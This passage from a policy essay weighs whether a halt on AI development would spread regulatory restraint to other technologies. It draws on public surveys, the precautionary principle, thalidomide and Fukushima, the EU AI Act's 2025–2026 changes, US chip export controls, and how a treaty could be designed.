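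The public also distinguishes between technologies. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 87% of Europeans expected solar energy to improve their lives, compared with 53% for biotechnology and 39% for nuclear energy.

The law offers better evidence that restraint can spread. The EU's treaties mention the precautionary principle only in connection with the environment, but in 2002 an EU court declared it a general principle that also covers public health and safety. A ban on AI could set a similar precedent, but if its legal basis were the danger of human extinction, the precedent would apply to very few technologies. One is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules. Immune systems might not recognise these bacteria, and 38 scientists warned in 2024 against creating them.

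Some spread would therefore be useful. Suppose stricter rules on dangerous biology halved the background hazard during a 50-year halt, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year. The halt would then be worthwhile in the earlier survival calculation if it brought AI risk below 18%, rather than below 15.9%.

### Whether a disaster would spread restraint faster

Supporters of a halt can reply that an AI disaster would discredit far more technology than a ban would. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that every new drug worked. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this law had more than halved the number of new drugs, though some researchers attribute part of the fall to other causes. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors. Matthew Neidell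 and colleagues estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices led to at least 1,280 deaths by 2014, because people heated their homes less.

If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen, governments would probably restrict biology as well as AI. Preventing that attack could protect vaccine research from years of additional controls. This benefit supports a halt only if milder safeguards would fail to prevent the attack. Marcus gives the example of airworthiness rules, which made people trust aeroplanes without stopping anyone from building better ones.

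The timing of a halt also matters. In many of the past cases, restrictions followed an accident that frightened people. A halt imposed before any AI disaster might do less to change attitudes towards other technologies, though it would also be harder to pass. After a disaster, people would already be frightened, so wider restrictions might follow even without a halt on AI.

### The AI rules of 2025 and 2026

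Recent AI laws have not made governments noticeably stricter about other technologies. The EU's AI Act banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, from February 2025 and imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August. That year the EU agreed to relax its rules on gene-edited crops. California began requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans, while President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, partly because AI data centres need electricity.

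Lawmakers have both loosened and tightened AI rules. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. These rules all fall far short of a halt, so they are weak evidence of what a halt would do.

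American export controls provide better evidence about enforcement. In October 2022 the government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and some of the equipment for making them. Over the next two years it added more chips, more equipment and advanced memory. A rule issued in January 2025 would have extended licensing to much of the world and to the files that contain the most capable AI models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, after strong opposition from chip companies. Controls on AI spread to related products, as Barnett would expect, but political resistance limited them.

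A treaty could make restraint less likely to spread to other technologies by narrowly defining what it covers and giving enforcement to a body with no other powers. It could also expire unless its members renewed it every few years. That would reduce the danger of a permanent ban, but a single powerful member could end the halt by refusing to renew it.
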